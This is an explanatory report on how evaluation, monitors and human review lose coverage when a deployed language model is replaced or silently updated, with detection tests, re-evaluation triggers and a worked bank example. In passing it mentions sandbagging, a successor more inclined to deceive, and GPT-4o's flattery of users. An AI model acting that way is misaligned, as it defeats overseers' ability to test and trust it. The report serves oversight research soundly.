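# Oversight and evaluation when an AI model is replaced or upgraded

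## What changes when a model is replaced, and what oversight rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do not stay in service for long. Most organisations that build products on them rent the model from the company that trained it, and that company decides when to withdraw it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put a model's working life at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24, and notes that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and four other models for shutdown on a single day, 23 October 2026. Customers also change models for their own reasons, such as price, speed or a move into a new region. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that Verint, whose question-answering system for customer-service centres handles 5.3 million chats a month, changes models about every 12 months.

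The incumbent is the model now in service, and the candidate is the model proposed to replace it. A snapshot is an identifiable version of a model that does not change after release. An alias is a model name that stays the same when the provider changes the snapshot behind it, so customers who call an alias can get a different model without choosing to, and sometimes without hearing about the change.

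An organisation usually knows a good deal about a model by the time it replaces it. It has test scores, logs, alarms tuned to a workable sensitivity, and staff who can guess which answers need a second look. After the replacement, it still relies on what it learned about the old model to trust the new one.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the general form of the difficulty. Suppose one study supports the inference C₁, from test results to how a system performs, and another supports C₂, from that performance to acceptable results in use. It does not follow that anyone has supported the whole chain:

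Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr(C) means that the evidence for C is good enough for the intended use. To connect C₁ to C₂, C₁ has to end where C₂ begins, with the same system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Replacing the model breaks this connection because C₁ ends at the incumbent and C₂ begins at the candidate, so someone has to justify the step between them. Reynolds accepts that much can carry over, including task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules. Claims about what the model outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially, and frequent releases don't justify skipping it.

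Reynolds borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations can fit rival generalisations. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green", but also fits a contrived rule that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. When a model is replaced, the rival rule is a natural one. A year of good logs fits "this snapshot refuses to disclose account details" just as well as "the assistant refuses to disclose account details", but only the second implies that the new model will also refuse.

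Successors are often better on average, so trust in the old model tends, if anything, to err on the side of caution. When Verint tested replacements for Claude 3 Haiku on its own questions, nine of the ten set-ups it scored had a higher estimated rate of correct answers, though for two of the nine the difference was within the margin of error. Two other candidates were never scored because they could not reliably produce the structured format that the rest of the product needs. Even a better model can fail to work with the systems built around the old one, including those used for oversight.

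### The kinds of change

Introducing a new model is only the most visible way to change a deployed system. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort these changes by layer. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Changes at the system layer keep the same weights but alter other parts of the system: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), safety classifiers, the documents the model can retrieve, its tools, the routing of requests to different models, and how much computation each answer may use. The surface layer covers differences between products, such as a provider's chatbot and its programming interface.

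New weights from a fresh training run are the largest change, because the new model may share none of the old one's internal features. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and customers often do it themselves. This seemingly modest change can weaken safety behaviour that the original developer trained in. *Q-realign* (2026) and similar work report this effect with benign as well as malicious data, and *Q-realign* reports that even an entirely benign dataset can noticeably raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) raises the same concern about small disturbances from any source, including random noise in the weights. Both papers propose a remedy, which creates some incentive to emphasise the problem.

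Quantization, which engineers may well see as routine maintenance, stores each weight at lower numerical precision, for instance in 4 bits, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. The evidence on how it affects safety is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that quantization built into training tends to weaken safety behaviour, while results for quantization applied after training are inconclusive. In one of those experiments, heavy compression made models easier to manipulate, while moderate compression may have made them harder to manipulate. *Q-realign* uses the compression step to restore safety behaviour that fine-tuning had removed.

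It seems more certain that ordinary quality measures can miss the damage when it occurs. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work by Kharinaev and colleagues in which compressed models reverted to unsafe behaviour while their perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed low. It also cites an experiment in which models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had removed. An operator who checked only perplexity after compressing a model would see no sign of either problem.

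The best-documented example of a system-layer change comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, complained that the model had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

- It had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium.
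- A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for more than an hour.
- A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more.

Anthropic had tested the prompt line for several weeks and found no regressions. Later it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing prompt lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. This is Anthropic's own account of its failure, and a 3% drop on one evaluation is not large. Still, users noticed the combined deterioration before the tests detected it.

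Evaluators should therefore test the configuration that will run. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion for systems that keep a memory or follow set workflows, where retained memory and tool policies can change behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

### Three forms of oversight

Evaluation before release means running chosen tests on a system and judging the results before users depend on it. It relies on the system tested being the same one that users get, which outsiders can rarely confirm. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they examined let a customer trace a live response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. Evaluation also relies on the tests resembling actual use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and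 Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most such tests take place in controlled settings, and that a model can give different answers to the same input. These limits apply even to a model that never changes, and replacing the model adds to them.

A monitor is an automatic check on a running model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal states. Typically it computes a score and raises a flag at or above some threshold. People set that threshold using the incumbent's scores, on the assumption that the candidate's scores will fall in the same range. How much this matters depends on what the monitor reads. A filter that reads only customers' messages is largely unaffected by a swap unless customers start writing differently. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, also depends on a given internal pattern meaning the same thing in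 the new model. It may not, and the probe can then stop working without any error message.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human supervision as people watching a system's operation and output and intervening when risk requires it. Watching succeeds only if the right information reaches the overseer, who notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill and an action that is feasible at the time. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from developers who study aggregate behaviour and from compliance officers who enforce rules.

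A replacement does most harm to interpretation, because interpretation draws on experience. A reviewer who has learned that the incumbent often makes mistakes on joint accounts, for example, will read those cases closely and skim the others. This remains a sensible use of limited time after the replacement only if the candidate makes the same kinds of mistakes.

None of the three forms of oversight can replace another. Reynolds observes that relying on monitoring instead of testing leaves the people the system serves to bear the consequences of uncertainty, and that testing in advance cannot anticipate later users and tasks. The forms also affect one another, so a flaw in one can pass into the others. Monitoring determines which cases staff see, and the faults that staff notice become test items. Verint's style check, for instance, searches answers for phrases such as "according to" because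 earlier versions of the system overused them.

### Coverage, and how it is lost

Coverage is the set of the running version's behaviours and traffic that are tested, monitored or supervised by something shown to work on that version. The last condition matters most, because an organisation can keep every test, alarm and reviewer and still have much less coverage if the model changes overnight and nobody has shown that the old checks work on the new one.

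The simplest way to lose coverage is to stop running a check. Kim studied 5,139 changes to open-source software that matched the official retirement of a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mention an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes add a line of testing code. Many of these projects are small, and developers may run tests without saying so, so the true rate of testing is probably higher. Even so, most developers seem to have changed the model's name without testing the replacement.

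Coverage also disappears when a check still runs but no longer works on the new version. The threshold may be wrong for that version, or the probe may rely on patterns that have changed. Kim's data include a simpler, related failure, in which error-handling code hid the loss of a retired model by returning something that looked like an answer. One breed-identification feature returned "Golden Retriever" for every animal, so an alarm that tested only whether the feature replied would not have gone off. Two coders found silent failures of this general kind in 14 of 180 genuine migrations.

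The new version may also do something that no check looks for. It can pass every existing test, with every monitor working as designed, and still behave badly in a way the incumbent never did. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. Tests written in response to past faults are especially likely to miss such behavior, because a new model's faults may not resemble the old one's.

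These losses need different remedies. An inventory of checks will show which ones nobody runs any more. To find a check that has stopped working, someone has to test it on cases taken from the candidate model, with answers that are already known. Open-ended searching is needed to find behaviours that nobody thought to look for, because the other two methods will miss them.

### The periods of a replacement

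A replacement that isn't rushed passes through five periods. No study appears to have measured which form of oversight is weakest in each. The third column of the table is therefore an inference from what each form needs to work, and individual cases will differ.

| Period | What happens | Weakest form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The team chooses and tests a candidate while the incumbent serves everyone | Human supervision | Nobody has worked with the candidate or learned its usual mistakes |
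| Overlap | Both models run, with the candidate on copied requests or a small share of live ones | Monitors | A threshold fitted to the incumbent now applies to two models, and the candidate barely moves the totals |
| Switch | The candidate takes all the traffic | Human supervision | The number of flags can jump within an hour, and the number of reviewers cannot |
| Settling in | The team adjusts prompts and thresholds to real use | Evaluation | The results predate release, and each adjustment takes the system further from what the team tested |
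| Retirement | The provider shuts down the incumbent | Evaluation | Nobody can run the incumbent again as a baseline |

Anthropic's experience supports the entry for overlap. Its three changes each reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation that was hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Separate figures for each version would presumably have made the pattern easier to see.

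Many organisations do not get all five periods. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models (95% confidence interval 79 to 84) came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days across all the changes tied to a completed retirement. If an application that migrated late was still in use, there was no overlap in which to compare the old and new models. Not all of these applications had broken. The coders classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a live service and 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and some of the software was probably idle.

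Longer notice seems to lower the late share a good deal. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. Customers of that interface had to rewrite code, which may have prompted them to plan, so the contrast probably overstates the effect of notice alone. Customers can sometimes get extra time through another company's service. Abraham and Bucknall record that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

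### An invented example: the complaints assistant

In this invented example, a bank rents a language model from an outside provider to answer customers' complaints by chat. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, roughly a ninth of the traffic of Verint's real system.

Before any release, the bank runs a suite of 2,000 test items, each a complaint with an agreed standard for a correct reply. In operation, an activation probe reads the incumbent's internal states and flags harmful messages, such as attempts to obtain another customer's details. The bank has set the probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless messages. For simplicity, each conversation counts as one message. A team that has worked with the incumbent since its launch reviews the flags and can handle 300 a day. The provider has now announced the incumbent's retirement, and the bank has identified a candidate to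 replace it.

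## Establishing which version is running

An evaluation protects users only if the model that serves them is the one somebody evaluated. Suppose the bank runs its 2,000 test items on the candidate on Monday, using an alias, and the provider points that alias at a newer snapshot on Wednesday. If the bank switches on Friday, its scores describe a model that no customer will use, and no error message will reveal the mistake. The incumbent can have the same problem, because a year of logs filed under one name may come from several snapshots. A comparison of old with new would then have no single old model as its baseline. Every later step of a replacement assumes that the team knows exactly which snapshots the incumbent and the candidate are, so the team needs to establish both first.

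### What providers disclose

The Silent Updates Scorecard, published by Abraham and Bucknall in August 2026, measures how far a customer can establish from public information which version is running. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. They asked 29 questions, on matters such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, about the public record of nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Four further questions cover seven hosts, companies such as Amazon (through Bedrock), Together AI and Replicate that run models for paying customers, often ones developed by others.

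| What an outsider can find | Providers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that contain a version or date | 9 |
| Published quantitative safety results | 7 |
| A documented name that customers can pin | 5 |
| A published list of the snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match a served answer to an evaluation | 0 |

Pinning a model means requesting it by a name that the provider commits to keeping on one snapshot. The drop from nine to five in the table means that a name can look pinned when it isn't. Conversely, Anthropic's names since the Claude 4.6 generation look unpinned because they carry no date, but they refer to fixed snapshots, according to its documentation. Abraham and Bucknall seem to make this mistake themselves, since they list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage but treat that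 generation's names as fixed in another.

Anthropic also gets partial credit for naming what it evaluated. Its system card (a developer's published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest values across several internal snapshots, including versions with safeguards removed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which is more typical, gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not connect them to the dated names that customers call, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Even a dated name in a response is only the provider's claim, and customers have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it match the ones in the report.

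One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The evidence is also entirely public, so a zero shows only that outsiders cannot verify something, and the company may still keep excellent internal records. The reported result for question C2, on whether a changelog describes changes in the behaviour of existing models, is inconsistent, with four of nine providers in the text and three in the code in the same sentence. The zeros seem more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall tried to refute each one by searching documentation and archived pages for counterexamples.

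### One name, several systems

DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months, so customers who never changed their code still got a new model about every two months. They could have tracked the changes by reading the release notes, but nothing in their own systems would have prompted them to check.

A change in the version behind a model's name could matter for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same name, which OpenAI can point to a different version. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI may not have changed the snapshot in between, but a deployer relying on the first result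 would have been wrong about the later behaviour either way.

Moving between hosts can change the system even when the weights stay the same. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not, so the same GPT-5 model can refuse different requests on each. Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, in a 4-bit format. Groq serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision, and six of the seven hosts publish no such information. Compression sometimes weakens safety behaviour, so a deployer who changes host to save money may also get a less safe model.

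Retirement dates also differ by platform. Claude 3 Haiku stayed on Bedrock after its developer retired it. The gap was wider for one Cohere model, which stayed there about eleven months after Cohere retired it. A regulator who checked only the developer's retirement list would conclude that these models were no longer available, while customers were still using them on Bedrock.

Replicate does better than the other hosts. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short string computed from the deployed package, so any change to the package produces a different string. Old versions can still be called by their hashes, so an evaluator who records the hash can return to the same package later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that tying an evaluation to a served model is technically feasible, and that seems right for a self-contained package. A large provider's system also includes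 routing and safety filters that may sit outside any one package. A hash of the weights alone would give customers a good deal more than they get now, but it would leave part of the system unidentified.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

When providers disclose little, outsiders can query a model and see whether its answers change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions and drew wide attention to the subject. In its most widely repeated result, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

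The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the test contained only primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. The decline disappeared when the test used 500 composite numbers instead, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023).

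The study's current abstract gives different figures for telling primes from composites, 84% in March and 51% in June. A switch from always guessing "prime" to always guessing "composite" would give two scores that add up to 100%, whatever the mix of numbers. These add up to 135%, so such a switch alone does not explain them. The critics' main distinction between capability and behaviour still holds, because a model can keep a capability but need a different prompt to show it. For oversight, the change in behaviour is a problem in itself, because a deployer's tests and thresholds depend on how the model behaves with the prompts in use.

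The study compared versions that were openly different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out. It shows how much two snapshots of "GPT-4" can differ, but not that a pinned snapshot drifts. Later writers sometimes cite it for more than it shows. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, mentions its finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, and describes this as happening without any version change.

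### Detecting an unannounced change

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but reliably answered questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt could also make several models claim to be Meta's LLaMA.

Comparing answers word for word fails for a different reason. Cai and colleagues ran 100 queries on two open models with random sampling turned off, and the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of their own copies. The same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware, or when the server happens to process a request alongside different neighbours. An outsider therefore has to compare distributions of answers, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality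 Testing*, set out how:

1. Fix the prompts and the settings. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, with at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.
2. Collect a reference sample of about ten answers per prompt, either from a copy of the model whose identity is certain or from the same service at an earlier date.
3. Collect the same number of answers from the service under test.
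4. Compute the distance between the two samples.
5. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One method is to pool the answers, shuffle them into two arbitrary groups and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the distributions differ.

For the distance, they count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Call this count k, let y and y′ be two reference answers and z and z′ two new ones, and let E stand for the average:

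D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

If nothing has changed, a new answer resembles a reference answer as closely as the reference answers resemble one another, and D is close to zero. Suppose that pairs within each sample agree at 12 positions on average, and mixed pairs at 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and the shuffling shows whether chance could easily produce a value that large. The method doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are correct, so it also suits tasks such as the bank's, where a good reply can take many forms.

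In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one company serves it) for four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost under a dollar. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B endpoint was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One author co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and state that no audited company saw the results before release.

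A flag shows a difference, which is not necessarily a deterioration. The distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their coding accuracy (R² of 0.39). An auditor also cannot tell from the flag whether the provider changed the weights, the system prompt or the serving software.

False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated. A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one audit, but an hourly test at that rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which misses more real changes unless the test becomes more sensitive.

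### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues get more information from each query by using log probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it outputs one, and some services return the logarithms of the largest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and averages each candidate token's log probability over repeated requests. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods, again judged by shuffling.

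They tested it on small, deliberate alterations to five open models and measured its performance by AUROC, here the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. The method reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for their test. The larger sum is negligible for a single bank but matters to anyone monitoring hundreds of endpoints.

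Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They flagged a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with openly released weights, where customers might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes remain suspected because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. Of the contacted providers named in the paper, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

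The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the visible text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. With sampling randomness set to its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which only one token appears.

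To find tied prompts, an auditor sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. The auditor samples each kept prompt 50 times as a reference and later checks it with three new samples. One prompt is not enough because, if two tokens are equally likely, three samples all show the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). A rule that raised an alarm whenever one token was missing would have a false-alarm rate of about 25%, so the method averages over five prompts. In live use, the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

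On a similar set of altered models, this approach reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.88 at a cost of $67. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these, recording that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. The method does not work on every endpoint, since about a fifth of those in a wider survey yielded no tied prompts.

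### What a passed test leaves open

None of these tests can certify that a service is running the version it claims to run. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance once the 8-bit share was down to 20%. A provider trying a new version on a fifth of its traffic could therefore go undetected without meaning to hide it. On smaller models, the test rarely detected 8-bit compression even when every answer came from the compressed version. This is much worse than the 77.4% suggests, but that figure summarizes results across several models and alterations, which can hide weak cases. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, also warns that a pass applies only to the prompts sampled.

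A dishonest provider could also recognise audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The strongest remedy that Cai and colleagues discuss is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which code and weights it is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3%. That slowdown looks manageable, but a customer cannot compel the provider to install the environment or offer the proofs.

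Contracts can also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine providers whose terms restrict benchmarking, either expressly or through clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. A provider is unlikely to enforce such terms against a bank that privately compares this month's answers with last month's, but the bank should read them before publishing anything.

### The version record

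Since no provider supplies a complete chain from answer to evaluation, the deployer has to keep its own record of what it tested and what it ran. Chishti and colleagues recommend logging the model's identifier and the time with every test run. That is a sensible minimum, but their example, "gpt-4-turbo" with a timestamp, shows its weakness, since a name without a date may be an alias. A fuller record has six entries:

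| Entry | What to write down | What can change under the same model name |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name called, the name returned, and whether the provider documents it as fixed | The snapshot behind an alias |
| Prompt | The full system prompt, with settings such as reasoning effort | Length, tone and quality of answers |
| Classifiers | Every filter before or after the model, including the host's defaults | Which requests the system refuses |
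| Precision | The numerical format, or "undisclosed" | Effects of compression, including on safety |
| Host | The company and product that serve the model | Filters, precision and retirement date |
| Date | When each test ran and when each setting took effect | Anything the provider did not announce |

If a system retrieves documents or calls tools, the configuration record needs entries for those as well. The record is useful only if it is kept with the results, so that readers can match each set of test scores and each stretch of logs to the configuration that produced it. Details that aren't known can be entered as "undisclosed", so that later readers know which differences between two runs can't be ruled out.

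The bank should also store a sample of the incumbent's answers, ten to each of 25 fixed prompts. These 250 answers cost very little to collect now, and nobody can collect them after the provider shuts the model down. The bank should collect a similar sample from the candidate on the day of testing, and another just before the switch, to check that the model going live is the one that passed. If the two candidate samples differ by more than chance would explain, the bank should review the test scores before customers depend on the model.

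Pinning is worth doing wherever a provider offers it, since it removes the most common cause of an unplanned change. But the provider promises only to keep the snapshot fixed, and the rest of the system can still change. In August 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers with no change of version. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and Chauvin and colleagues note that they remained undetected for weeks. Chishti and colleagues describe a smaller incident in which a database function written by the same model passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through a web page that shows no fixed version, so ordinary variation could explain the difference.

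Setting the temperature (the control for random sampling) to zero reduces variation within a snapshot but does not affect whether the snapshot stays in place. A host may also serve a different model under a precise-looking name. Together AI's changelog shows that customers who requested version 0.3 of Mistral's 7B model received a 14B model. Groq's release notes describe a similar policy of automatically redirecting requests for old Llama models to newer variants. A deployer who pins a model should therefore find out what the host does with the name once the model is retired. If the host redirects calls instead of letting them fail, the deployer may not notice that the answers come from a model it has not tested.

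## Deciding when a change requires new evaluation

The bank can see from its version record that something has changed, but not whether the change needs testing. A full evaluation is expensive because people have to judge many of the 2,000 replies. A provider can alter a prompt, filter or routing rule in any week, so running a full evaluation after every change would soon exhaust the budget. Testing only announced new models is affordable, but it would have missed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which kept the old model's name, and the prompt line that made Claude Code worse.

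Suppose the assistant changes 40 times a year, only two of the changes are new models, and one change in 20 does real harm, whatever its type. A full evaluation costs $20,000 and always finds the harm. Evaluating every change would cost $800,000 a year. Evaluating only the two new models would cost $40,000 but miss, on average, 1.9 of the two harmful changes expected each year.

A cheap screening test after every change offers a middle course, with a full evaluation only when the screen raises an alarm. Let n be the number of changes a year, p the share that are harmful, s the cost of a screen and F the cost of a full evaluation. Let a be the share of harmful changes that the screen catches, and b the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then:

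Yearly cost = n·s + n·[p·a + (1 − p)·b]·F

Harmful changes missed = n·p·(1 − a)

If a screen costs $200, catches 80% of harmful changes and flags 10% of harmless ones, the bank runs 5.4 full evaluations a year. It spends $116,000 a year in total and misses one harmful change every two and a half years. If the screen catches only 40% of harmful changes, spending falls to $100,000 and the misses triple. A poor screen therefore looks like a saving, and the bank can't easily tell how many harmful changes its screen would catch, because testing that requires examples of harmful changes that have not happened yet.

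### What each trigger misses

A re-evaluation trigger is a stated condition under which someone must test a changed model again, such as an alarm from the bank's screen. Developers and legislators have used five main kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | When it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Further training has used more than a set amount of computation | Prompts, filters, tools and small fine-tunes |
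| Measured capability | Scores on chosen benchmarks move by a set amount | Worse behaviour from an equally able model |
| Measured behaviour | Answers to a fixed set of prompts shift by a set amount | Anything those prompts do not touch |
| Changed component | Someone edits a listed part of the system | Changes that the provider does not announce |
| Elapsed time | A fixed period has passed since the last test | Harm done between two test dates |

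Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can count it before testing anything, but it was always a rough guide to what a model can do and has become a worse one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. An early version of Anthropic's policy used a related measure. It called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, reproduced on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

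A capability trigger measures what the model can do directly rather than through a proxy, but it works only if the model shows its ability during the test. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real use, as a risk that still needs research. It suggests either finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. Neither approach helps with a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but more likely to misuse its abilities.

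A behaviour trigger should compare each new version of the model with the last version that had a full evaluation. Suppose the bank tests again whenever the refusal rate moves by more than two percentage points, and each of ten updates raises the rate by one point. If the bank compares each version only with the one before, the updates will never set off the trigger, although the rate will have risen by ten points. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would set it off at the third update.

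Testing at fixed intervals is a useful backstop for customers whose provider tells them little, because time is the only trigger that requires no knowledge of what has changed. The interval is hard to choose. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested every three months, and it once finished three days late because its teams wanted to improve their methods. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That seems a fair reason, but many models are now in use for only six to twelve months, so a six-month interval may trigger only one or two evaluations before a model is retired.

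### A proposal that combines three triggers

Existing rules tend to rely on phrases such as "material change". Abraham and Bucknall criticise these phrases for rarely having a measurable threshold. They propose three triggers, each with its own consequence, so that a minor edit does not impose the same burden as a major one.

- A capability trigger applies when benchmark scores shift beyond a set amount, when refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or when a dangerous capability appears for the first time. The provider must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
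- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated distance, or when the model becomes measurably worse at producing a required format. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when someone modifies any part of the system layer, such as the system prompt or a safety classifier. The provider must then log the change publicly within a fixed period.

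The component trigger adds most to current practice because existing obligations apply mainly to the model's weights. It requires no measurement and little effort. A deployer, researcher or regulator who learns that a filter has changed can decide independently whether to rerun tests.

A weakness of this scheme is that a prompt edit with serious effects leads to a full re-evaluation only if the provider's fixed tests detect those effects. If an update causes a model to flatter its users, its benchmark scores and refusals may barely change. The drift trigger might well register the change, but the provider would only have to add a paragraph of documentation. A deployer who adopts the scheme should probably require testing, as well as documentation, when drift is large.

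Abraham and Bucknall themselves raise another objection, that a provider who knows which tests decide its obligations may optimise for those tests while the model's behaviour outside them gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. It can happen without dishonesty, because a developer who uses the reference tests to choose among candidate snapshots will tend to pick one that suits those tests. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

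Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, and they expect providers to resist the extra cost and scrutiny. They also design the scheme for models that a company hosts itself. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model, and nobody can report every change.

### What developers commit to

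Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) requires risk analyses both on a schedule and when capability increases significantly. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on catastrophic risks, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a newly deployed model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy does not define "significantly". The comparison with models already analysed is sensible because small, unexamined improvements would eventually add up to a significant one and require an analysis.

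The trigger for public models depends only on capability. If a successor is no more capable but more inclined to deceive, the policy lets Anthropic wait to cover it until the next Risk Report, which may be months away. In practice, the system cards Anthropic publishes with its releases partly fill this gap because they include tests of behaviour. Anthropic also commits to keeping the safeguards described in a Risk Report in place or reporting noteworthy departures from them, usually in the next report. This resembles a component trigger, although outsiders may learn of a change long after it happened.

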